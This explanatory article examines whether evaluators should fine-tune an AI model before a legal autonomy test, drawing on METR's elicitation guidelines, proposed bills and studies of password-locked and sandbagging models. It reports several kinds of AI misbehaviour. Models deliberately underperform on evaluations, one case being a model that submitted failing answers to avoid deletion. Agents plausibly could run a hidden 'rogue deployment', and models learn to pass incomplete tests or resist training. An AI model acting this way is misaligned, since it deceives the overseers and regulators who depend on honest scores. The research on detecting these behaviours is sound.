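# Fine-tuning a model on agentic tasks before a legal test of its autonomy

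## Autonomy tests and where fine-tuning enters them

An autonomy test is a test, set by law or regulation, of how well an AI model completes long tasks without human help. A model that reaches the test's threshold becomes subject to legal duties or prohibitions that do not apply to other models. Researchers already run similar tests on new models, but the legal version is so far only an idea. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data or tasks. It can change a model's score, sometimes enough to move it across the threshold. A statute that relies on the score therefore has to specify whether the evaluator may fine-tune the model first, and on what.

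The test would consist of agentic tasks, which take many steps of planning, using tools and correcting errors. For example, a model asked to move a program to a different software library has to read the code, edit dozens of files, run the result, work out why it crashes and try again. A language model only produces text, so developers connect it to software, called scaffolding, that runs its commands on a computer and returns the results to it.

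### Why a limit on autonomy needs a measurement

Some proposals would keep AI as a tool that people direct. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and capability. Systems with only one of these properties worry him least. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but can do little else, and AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, is superb at one game and easy to control. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and Aguirre would permit them under careful management. He would prohibit systems that combine all three by being highly autonomous, general and capable.

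This scheme therefore doesn't prohibit autonomy by itself. But if a language model is already general and highly capable, its autonomy decides whether anyone may build it, and a regulator cannot determine that autonomy from the model's design. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or, with the right scaffolding, work through a codebase for hours. The computing power used in training is easier to check, and several bills use it to decide which developers they cover, but it gives little direct evidence of how long the model can work alone.

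METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, has published an early suite of tasks as an example of how autonomy could be measured. Each task's difficulty rating is the time a person with the relevant expertise would need to complete it. An eight-hour task would therefore take a skilled person a working day, however long the model takes. The hardest tasks would take experienced people a week. The suite comes with a protocol for combining the results into one overall score.

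METR says such a score roughly reflects the ability to do engineering and research unaided at a professional level, and is not closely tied to any particular way a model might cause harm. The suite also had few difficult tasks. A legislature that borrowed the method would still have to explain why a given score should trigger a prohibition. Aguirre asks for something more demanding of autonomous systems, a guarantee consisting of a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe the number. A count of completed tasks provides no such guarantee, and although it shows what a model can do alone, it doesn't show whether people could stop it.

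### Where the law stands

As of early December 2026, no law in force contains an autonomy test. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which Recital 12 explains, covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and a system with very little autonomy can satisfy that wording. An annex to the Act also lists a model's level of autonomy among the factors that the European Commission may weigh in deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but it doesn't specify a task or a score. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act covers how to evaluate such models, but it sets no pass mark for autonomy either.

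Elsewhere, legislators concerned with frontier models (the most capable models of their time) have mostly turned to safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus that developers should implement and publish them.

The wording closest to an autonomy criterion is in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" a set of characteristics. One is the ability to make software operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments". The system must also be able to match or exceed human performance across most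 domains, and show the potential to alter itself in ways that could plausibly evade human control.

The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of very large models to take part. A developer that refused, or that released such a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. This penalty would not depend on test results. The bill does not define "long stretches" in hours, set a pass mark, or specify whether testers may fine-tune the model. A threshold could be set later, because the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements within 360 days of enactment.

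*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar's summary of the ban they proposed in September 2026, uses the same phrase about easy modification. Its definition requires either capabilities that match or exceed human ones across a broad range of tasks, or the capability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It does not treat autonomy as a separate condition. A new federal agency would write the rules for reviewing models. In mid-September there was no timetable for a vote on this or the other AI bills then before the Senate, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

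Three broader bills have more detail on testing. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each have a regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. All three remain proposals. They differ in how near they come to measuring autonomy:

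- The FRONTIER Act starts from harm. In the July 2026 version that the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) summarises, a catastrophic risk involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model's part in the incident could be a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an escape from its developer's control. An evaluator would have to argue from a task score to the likelihood of such an event.
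- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body for AI testing, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A regulator with that power might well write an autonomy test into its rules, although Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

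Outside Congress, the campaign group ControlAI has written a *UK ASI Draft Bill* that would ban superintelligence and also monitor and restrict its precursors. A European think tank, interface, suggests classifying AI agents by their autonomy as a first step towards legal categories and liability rules. Either plan would need an agreed way to grade models short of superintelligence, and a test of long tasks is an obvious candidate.

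### What happens to the model before the score

A model's score on an autonomy test depends on the test conditions. Suppose one evaluator pastes each task into a chat window and records the response, while another gives the same model a command line and a place to keep notes, and trains it to use them. The second evaluator will probably report a higher score, though neither has made a mistake. If the legal threshold lies between the two scores, whether the model is restricted depends on which evaluator tested it. A legal threshold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test conditions.

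Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A *latent capability* is one that the model has but does not show until someone prompts, equips or trains it in the right way. In guidelines from 2024, METR recommends measuring what a model could do with a plausible amount of elicitation. It gives two reasons, both directly relevant to regulation. Anyone who steals a model or downloads it after an open release can fine-tune it, as can the developer's staff. Even when outsiders cannot modify the model itself, users will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what they might achieve.

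A developer might also cheat by adjusting a model so that it fails the tasks in the test but keeps most of the underlying ability. This is a form of *sandbagging*, which means deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the model holds back or its developer has trained it to do badly. Active elicitation makes this harder to do.

METR's guidelines call for at least "basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, and general agency" before scoring, and rule out training on solutions to the test tasks. A wide range of possible training falls between these two rules. METR allows part of it, letting evaluators train the model on a separate set of practice tasks if they try not to overfit to those tasks. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method. That is reasonable enough for research guidance, but a statute would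 need more precise limits because a company's right to sell its product could depend on them.

It would also need staff. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this amount of elicitation within a month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a policy blueprint, points out that a requirement for government assessment is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. Each extra round of training that a test requires adds to CAISI's workload.

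### The kinds of fine-tuning

A developer first trains a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then uses much less data to change the weights, the internal numbers that this training set. It is more disputed than other elicitation methods because it changes the weights, while a prompt or a new tool does not.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate worked examples. For agentic tasks, these are usually *trajectories*. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including every action and its result, such as a command, the error message it produced, and the corrected command. A person or another model may have made the attempt.

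*Reinforcement learning* trains a model without worked examples. The model attempts a task many times, a program or judge scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make actions from the better attempts more likely. The model can therefore find methods that no one demonstrated, but it can also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

*Held-out tasks* are test tasks that the evaluator keeps out of all training and out of any decisions made during it, such as when to stop. If a model has practised on the test tasks, a high score may show only that it remembers the solutions.

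Fine-tuning also differs in its purpose. *General agentic fine-tuning* teaches instruction following, tool use and persistence without targeting the kinds of task in the test. *Task-specific fine-tuning* uses the same kinds of task as the test, but never the test tasks themselves. If the test consists of long software repairs, general training might consist of small errands in a simulated office, where the model has to find a file, enter its contents in a form, notice that the form has rejected a date and try again without waiting for permission. Task-specific training would consist of repairing different faults in other programs. The two types overlap somewhat, because practising software repair also trains persistence.

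### The dispute, and an invented case

Supporters of fine-tuning before the test argue that it reveals an ability the model already had, so a score without it understates what the developer has built. Opponents think the training creates the ability, which would mean the test is scoring a new system made by the evaluator.

The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" in the U.S. Senate bill partly supports the case for fine-tuning before the test, because it covers what a model could do after a change as well as what it does now. The bill leaves open how much training still counts as easy modification, and whether training on the kinds of task used in the test would qualify.

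Suppose a statute classes a model as autonomous, and restricts it accordingly, if it completes at least half of 100 secret tasks, each representing about eight hours of skilled human work. A developer submits Model M. The evaluator measures its *as-supplied score*, which is its score before any training by the evaluator. The evaluator then fine-tunes copies of M and measures a *trained score* for each kind of training.

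| Condition of Model M | Tasks completed out of 100 | Status if the statute adopts this score |
|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 38 | Not autonomous |
| After general agentic fine-tuning | 46 | Not autonomous |
| After task-specific fine-tuning | 57 | Autonomous |

The developer submitted one model, and the tasks and pass mark are the same in every row. M falls 12 tasks short of the threshold as supplied and 4 short after general training, but clears it by 7 after training on tasks like those in the test. Its legal status therefore depends only on which rule is used. The developer can correctly say that the model it submitted failed more than 60 of the 100 tasks, but the regulator can also correctly reply that M needed only further training to complete more than half of them.

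## What a score without fine-tuning leaves out

Model M's as-supplied score of 38 counts all 62 of its failures alike. M might have failed one task because it misunderstood the program it was repairing, and another because it stopped halfway to ask whether it should continue, when nobody was there to answer. The first failure is evidence of limited ability, but a little training can change the behavior that caused the second. The developer may also have trained M to do badly on purpose, in which case the score understates what M can already do.

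### How METR's guidelines treat failures

The three concerns behind METR's 2024 guidelines (modified weights, inventive users and tampering by the developer) justify different amounts of training. A thief can fine-tune a stolen model, so an evaluator who fine-tunes it is only doing what the thief could do. Users of a closed model can usually change only their prompts and tools, so fine-tuning substitutes for the trial and error of many thousands of people and could go beyond what they would find. Tampering justifies whatever training is needed to undo it, even training that closely resembles the test.

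The guidelines set the same minimum in every case. Besides the basic fine-tuning, evaluators should give the model a command line, room to reason in writing, and a way to manage tasks too long for its context (the amount of text it can take in at once). The model should then be no worse than the previous generation at basics such as following instructions and using tools in the right format. If several versions exist, evaluators should score the strongest. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, is less demanding. It recommends reading transcripts and fixing superficial failures, but lists further training on similar tasks only as a bonus.

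After this basic work, METR has evaluators run the model on practice tasks and sort its remaining failures into three types, so that they don't have to do all possible elicitation themselves. The "budget" in the table is the limit on how much text the model may process during a task.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the practice tasks | Treatment in the scored test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix exists and works on almost any task | The model submits its answer unchecked, with plenty of budget left | Fix it or patch over it | Fix it and rerun the task, patch over it and continue, or count the run as a success |
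| Real: no obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to remove it through training or better scaffolding | Let the failure stand |
| Tradeoff: an easy fix exists for this task but may cause trouble on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Look for a reasonable fix, or decide to patch over it | Let the failure stand if the evaluator tried a general fix; otherwise patch over it |

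Evaluators repeat the practice stage until they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. They may stop sooner if they have addressed the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing. They run the scored test only after the practice stage ends.

Bugs in the test always count as spurious. METR suggests some signs that a model's own habit is spurious too: an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct the mistake, the model makes it repeatedly, and the model mostly errs in the same direction. Always assuming a task is easier than it is would count as spurious, but misjudging difficulty in both directions probably wouldn't.

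An evaluator can correct many spurious failures without changing M's weights. If M stops to ask for permission, the evaluator can restart it from that point with an instruction to continue. If 12 of M's 62 failures were like this, and M completed those tasks once restarted, it would reach the threshold of 50 without fine-tuning. But doing this by hand is slow, and METR warns that finding and correcting failures during the test may take a lot of labour. Fine-tuning can instead remove the habit of stopping for permission from every run.

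Two careful evaluators could also sort the failures in the same transcript differently. METR counts giving up on a task with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on a particular approach as a tradeoff. The score would be too high if evaluators treated too many failures as spurious, and too low if an easily fixable weakness never showed up as a distinct failure. This is tolerable in research, but a developer whose product is two tasks over the threshold would dispute how the failure in every run was sorted.

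The guidelines offer some protection against careless or biased sorting. Evaluators record why each failure happened, and a third party can check these explanations against the transcripts. A low success rate on fairly easy tasks is a warning that the elicitation went wrong. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

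### What METR has found since 2024

The three types were a guess by METR, which had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into them naturally. The question still appears to be open. The research updates listed in METR's *Notes* up to mid-November 2026 include no test of the three types, although two of the updates are relevant to how much elicitation matters.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version did. In METR's later *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic tested whether scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models would beat METR's general ones. The test measured time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes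 about half the time. The comparison suggests that the gains from better elicitation shrink once an evaluator has competent scaffolding software.

Neither Anthropic's Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex was clearly better than METR's scaffold. Jurkovic resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times the budget barely changed its result.

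The transcripts also contained failures that look spurious. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user. The scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and Jurkovic rescored them. Other mistakes are harder to classify. In one run, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

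This comparison did not change the models' weights. METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) covers experiments that did, though for a different ability, which was following instructions about how to write the chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before its answer. Fine-tuning on only 240 examples improved this ability, including on a separate set of tests, where METR reports that the average across four models rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

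A model that scores very low as supplied can triple its score after a small amount of training, though in this experiment the score stayed low. The experiment didn't include long tasks, so it gives little evidence of how much fine-tuning would change an autonomy score. It also couldn't show whether the models had the ability before training, because nobody knew what they could do.

### Recovering an ability that researchers hid

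To find out whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they can measure independently. METR suggests running an evaluation on such a model as an optional check. If the evaluation works, hiding the ability shouldn't lower the final score.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that answer well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They did this by fine-tuning a capable model on examples that paired problems containing the password with strong answers and problems without it with weak answers. They then tried to recover the ability through further training that never used the password. Because they knew how well the model scored with the password, they could measure how much of the gap between its scores with and without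 the password each method closed.

The capable models were small, with about 7 billion weights each, and came from the DeepSeek and Mistral families. The main experiments used four tasks:

- 3,837 programming problems
- 12,500 mathematics problems
- 3,726 exercises in explaining why a piece of code was wrong
- 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge

For each task, the researchers set aside 30% of the problems for the recovery training and a separate 20% for scoring.

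With supervised fine-tuning, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that needed a long answer. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. With enough demonstrations, scores came close to those with the password on every task except explaining faulty code, where they improved quickly and then stalled below that level.

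Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the model's ability in the others, usually even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject where Greenblatt and colleagues had not hidden the model's ability did little to unlock the rest.

A later paper, *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), used password-locked models to compare several elicitation techniques, including worked examples in the prompt, training the model not to refuse requests, and supervised fine-tuning. *Exploration Hacking* by Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) summarises the work and reports that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. This supports fine-tuning over prompting alone, but it doesn't settle how much training an evaluator needs to do.

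Password-locking is a simplified version of the real problem. The model learns one rule (perform well if the password is there), and a simple rule may be easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern on very small models that learned the lock from the start of training. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but the amount was still small. The researchers had also trained most of the capable models to do the hidden task especially well, which may have made the ability easier to recover than one a developer never worked on.

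They define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt can ask for a professional translation, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. The experiments therefore show that fine-tuning can recover an ability that a prompt could have revealed, but not that every gain from fine-tuning is a recovery.

### Where fine-tuning falls short

The good results depended on the quality of the demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the trained model did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than it did when given the password. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't close the gap. The researchers point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and argue that their result makes such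 a test weaker evidence.

The same problem could affect an autonomy test. Trajectories for tasks that take a skilled person a week are expensive to produce, so an evaluator may have to collect them from an older model. If the new model is much better than the old one, its score may be too low even after fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations, but it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model produce 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. Such training recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faulty code. It recovered less in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution. A model locked into producing random text never improved, because it had no successes to reinforce.

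Fine-tuning on long agentic tasks is likely to be difficult even when nobody has hidden the model's abilities. If a model almost never completes an eight-hour task, its attempts contain few successes to learn from. Partial credit or shorter practice tasks might help. Jang and colleagues showed that a model can also learn to resist reinforcement learning, although supervised fine-tuning quickly restored the suppressed abilities.

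### Sandbagging on selected tasks

An evaluator facing a real sandbagging model would have no password to check against and wouldn't know whether the model was hiding anything. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and two other organisations. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

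In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train anything. They judged only one of the five models correctly, suspecting all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. They took one successful transcript from a stronger model for each kind of task, trained each suspect on it repeatedly, and looked for a jump in its score. This exposed Cedar, the sandbagger they had missed, but they still judged only two models correctly.

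Fine-tuning was an unreliable way to identify sandbagging models because honest models improved too. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, so the investigators continued to suspect it. Fine-tuning was much better at recovering hidden performance. One demonstration of the right kind of task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the investigators ran out of time to try it on the second, Oak, and the researchers confirmed that result only after the game. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers remove possible sandbagging by training on the same kinds of task as the evaluation. This task-specific fine-tuning goes beyond METR's minimum.

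The kind of training matters. Oak underperformed only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles that require a command line. Training it on a reasoning task raised its score on that task by 7 points but didn't improve its hacking. Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, improved widely after training on almost any of them. Greenblatt and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since training improved performance on new subjects only when it included material on which the model had been underperforming.

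General agentic fine-tuning might therefore miss a carefully targeted deception. Suppose a developer trained M to fail at long software repairs and nothing else. M would already perform office tasks at its full ability, so fine-tuning it on those tasks might not remove its failures on software repairs. A statute that allowed only general fine-tuning would give up some protection against this kind of cheating.

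Task-specific training can also raise a score too much. After training on one demonstration, Oak's score on the hacking puzzles rose by about 35 points. The password that stopped its deliberate underperformance raised the score by only 13, so most of the gain from training had another source. Several models also learned to win almost every game of noughts and crosses, because the opponent always made the same moves and the model could repeat the demonstration. The investigators had kept whichever trained version scored highest on the evaluation, so the scored tasks influenced the training. An autonomy test with held-out tasks couldn't choose a version that way.

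The game also had few tasks like those in an autonomy test. Most of its tasks had clear answers and took little time. Both sandbagging models were made from Llama 3.3 70B. Taylor and colleagues note that producing an exemplary demonstration may be impossible for open-ended work such as research.

It is less clear how often real models sandbag. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of an AISI report, says that models can sometimes underperform when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes a more worrying case in which a model worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. The situation was artificial, but an autonomy test that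 can lead to a ban would also penalise doing well. According to METR, recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability.

Software tasks may be somewhat harder to fail on purpose. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts that made models more aware of being tested also made them underperform more, except on coding tasks. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to fail but still wrote correct code. This gives little reassurance about models that a developer deliberately trains to fail. Oak often failed its hacking puzzles by making faulty tool calls.

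### Judging a closed model as users receive it

An honest developer can still object to fine-tuning. If it keeps M's weights on its own servers and customers use M only through a website, no customer will ever have the version that the evaluator trained. Regulators normally test a product as sold, and they don't fail a car because a mechanic could remove its speed limiter. On this view, the as-supplied score of 38 is the one that describes the product.

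The objection is partly right. As *Frontier Lag* argues, a claim about a model's ability made without describing the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration. The deployed product is also a configuration, and it's the one most people will encounter. If a law is meant only to control what companies sell, that configuration should have its own score.

Even so, an unattended test can underrate the product. When M stops to ask whether to continue, the test records a failure, but a customer would type "yes" and M would carry on. A customer who wanted M to work overnight could have a few lines of code type "yes" every time, so the developer might argue that M wasn't working alone, but the argument would be weak. A fair test of the product would at least work around failures like this one, which doesn't require fine-tuning.

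Theft is the most familiar reason to fine-tune a model before testing it. In the threat model that METR (2024) describes, a stolen model can do harm without escaping by itself or having harmful goals. METR accepts that strong guarantees against theft would remove the concern about fine-tuning by outsiders, but a regulator would need good evidence for those guarantees, since a company can't recall stolen weights. Preventing theft doesn't address the concern at all if the developer plans to release the model openly, because outsiders could then fine-tune it without stealing it.

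Some companies keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples and gets access to a version of the model trained on them. Here the objection supports some training by the evaluator, because customers can train the product they receive. An evaluator could use the same service, with the same limits on what data it accepts, so that the score would describe a model a customer could buy.

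The objection also leaves out the company's own staff, who can fine-tune a model whenever they like. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. METR judged it plausible that such agents could have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate without any person knowing about it or having approved it, and that they had a reason to do so. It concluded that they could not have kept a large one hidden from investigators who were looking for it. These findings concern internal models, so they don't depend on what the public can buy.

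Later upgrades are a weaker reason to fine-tune before the test, because the law could require a new test whenever the developer changes the model. The developer would then be responsible for the version it had released. But frequent retesting is expensive, and a customer can build better scaffolding without telling anyone. METR's comparison suggests that another well-made scaffold may add little, at least for the two models tested. Further agentic training is a more serious concern, and a product score doesn't show how close the model would be to the threshold after such training.

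The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the law restricts. If it restricts sale, there is a good case for judging the product as users receive it, provided the developer has secure weights, offers no fine-tuning and retests after every upgrade, and the evaluator has dealt with spurious failures and checked for sandbagging. Aguirre's proposal would prohibit building certain systems at all. Under a law like that, a model's status can't depend on whether customers can fine-tune it, because the restriction would apply before there were any customers.

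## How agentic fine-tuning is done and what it adds

To train Model M before scoring it, an evaluator can use supervised fine-tuning on successful trajectories, reinforcement learning, or both. Many projects start with supervised fine-tuning and then use reinforcement learning. The gains vary widely. Some open models have more than doubled their scores, but when OpenAI trained one of its own models on hacking challenges, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

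### Imitating successful attempts

Most public experiments involve software repair, because a project's own tests can check the result automatically. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from Python projects, each screened by people for quality. A model reads a bug's description, edits the code, and gets credit if the tests pass.

The procedure in *SWE-Next* (2026) is typical:

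1. The researchers choose repair tasks from code repositories that do not appear in SWE-bench.
2. An agent system running two strong models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, attempts the tasks.
3. The researchers select about 3,700 of the resulting trajectories.
4. They train a student model on this set, going through it up to four times.
5. They score the student on SWE-bench.

The training in step 4 works one action at a time. At each point in a trajectory, the model receives what an agent would have seen by then (the task, the earlier commands and their output), and the training program looks up the probability that the model gives to the action that came next. If hₜ is the history before step t and aₜ is the recorded action, training tries to reduce

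loss = −Σ log p(aₜ | hₜ)

The loss falls as the recorded actions become more probable, so each small change to the weights makes the model slightly more likely to act as the stronger agent did. The new weights run in the same scaffolding as the old ones. A single trajectory provides many training samples. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026), which concerns models that operate a desktop computer, 93,000 trajectories produced 3.1 million samples.

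The loss measures only how closely the model matches the recorded actions, not whether they were useful or whether different ones would have worked. Researchers therefore filter the trajectories before training. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) kept only successful attempts and then removed those with inconsistent formatting, which left 8,209 trajectories. Filtering doesn't catch everything, since an agent can waste 20 steps and still finish the task, and a model trained on that attempt will learn to waste them too.

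A student can also get into situations its teacher never faced. If the teacher always edits the right file, its trajectories don't show what to do after editing the wrong one. On a task with hundreds of steps, an early mistake can leave the student with a history unlike anything in its training. This problem is in addition to the weakness Greenblatt and colleagues found with demonstrations from a poor teacher.

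Fine-tuning on badly matched data can make a model much worse. *ProCUA-SFT* reports the results of fine-tuning UI-TARS 7B, a small model that works through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, on AgentNet, a public set of 22,500 human trajectories. The share of tasks the model completed in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, fell from 26.3% to 8–10%. A regulator using the second score would have treated the model as far less autonomous than it was when the developer supplied it. A drop like this is evidence of a problem with the training, so an evaluator needs the original model's score for comparison.

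### Learning from checked results

To train a model on software repair with reinforcement learning, the evaluator needs an isolated copy of a computer for each task, containing the faulty program along with tests that the model can't see. The model starts afresh on each attempt, and the tests score the attempt, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

A widely used method called GRPO compares the attempts at one task with each other. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose M tries a repair eight times and succeeds twice. The average is 0.25, so each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The updated model then makes a new round of attempts.

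If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Practice tasks therefore have to be ones the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Long tasks add another difficulty, because a single pass or fail at the end has to serve as feedback on every action. If a successful attempt includes a pointless detour, basic GRPO reinforces the detour along with the steps that mattered.

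When the tasks suit the model, the gains can be very large. *SEED* (2026) covers household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. With prompting alone, the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct completed 8.2% of the tasks in the benchmark's "unseen" section. It completed 70.9% after training with GRPO and 86.2% with the researchers' own method. Compared with GRPO, their method raised the score on heating tasks from 59.3% to 94.3% but lowered the score on cleaning tasks by about 3 points.

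Reinforcement learning needs more engineering than imitation. *Skywork-SWE* left it for future work because every practice task needs a working environment in which a program can verify the result. For desktop tasks, *OSGym* (2025) describes software that runs 1,024 copies of the environment at once and collects about 1,420 trajectories a minute. The OSGym team wrote 244 task prompts in the style of OSWorld, without copying its tasks, and had existing agents attempt them. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on the resulting trajectories, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model completed 56.3% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld.

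If the tests that score a repair are incomplete, the model may learn to pass them without fixing the fault. If the practice environment has internet access, the model may learn to look up answers. In both cases, its practice scores rise without it getting better at the work.

In *SWE-Master* (2026), a model with 32 billion weights solved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified after imitation and 61.4% after further training with reinforcement learning. When the researchers let each version try every task eight times and used a simulated check to pick the most promising attempt, the scores rose to 70.2% and 70.8%. The advantage from reinforcement learning therefore shrank from 3.6 points to 0.6, so much of its benefit seems to have been consistency. Consistency is valuable in an unattended agent, but it will barely raise the score on a test that allows many tries.

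### OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, investigated how dangerous a determined outsider could make it. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as such an adversary might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

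For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that require breaking into a program or file to recover a hidden piece of text. The challenges were at high-school and college level, though some had no difficulty rating. The model had a web browser and a command line with security tools installed. To prevent cheating, the researchers blocked websites that o3, another OpenAI model, listed as containing solutions, along with almost any page that contained a challenge's name or hidden text.

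They used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, for early stopping, which means ending training when scores on separate tasks stop improving. They first removed the challenges that overlapped with their other sets, and they reserved the professional-level ones for the final evaluation.

The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the trained model is 3 percentage points below o3. The researchers also tested models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to chain several attacks together. Every model scored 0% without hints. The paper implies some success with hints, but the model card records none.

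Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures they saw to general agentic weaknesses. The model wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood time limits, misused tools, and guessed an answer or dropped a promising approach too soon. Some of these would count as spurious failures under METR's 2024 guidelines, yet they persisted after training on hundreds of relevant challenges, so task-specific fine-tuning may not remove them.

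The browser helped little. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up information that helped with the challenge only 4% of the time. Training the model not to refuse could not help either, because the original never refused these tasks. In biology, by contrast, the researchers reported substantial improvements on many tests, partly because the trained model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still scored below o3 on most of these tests.

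They tried imitation as well, using successful trajectories from an internal forerunner of o3. This didn't help, even when they had gpt-oss reword the messages in its own style to make them a closer match. Having the model choose between several possible next steps gave only a minor improvement. They also estimated how far simple repetition would go, using the formula

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

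Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is its chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

The small gain has other possible explanations. The professional challenges counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, and this measure can hide an improvement in consistency, as the *SWE-Master* results suggest. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and had gaps, and that their scaffolding was simple. A better-resourced attempt might have gained more. But few regulators will have training software as good as OpenAI's, so the study is a reason not to assume that an evaluator's fine-tuning will always raise a score.

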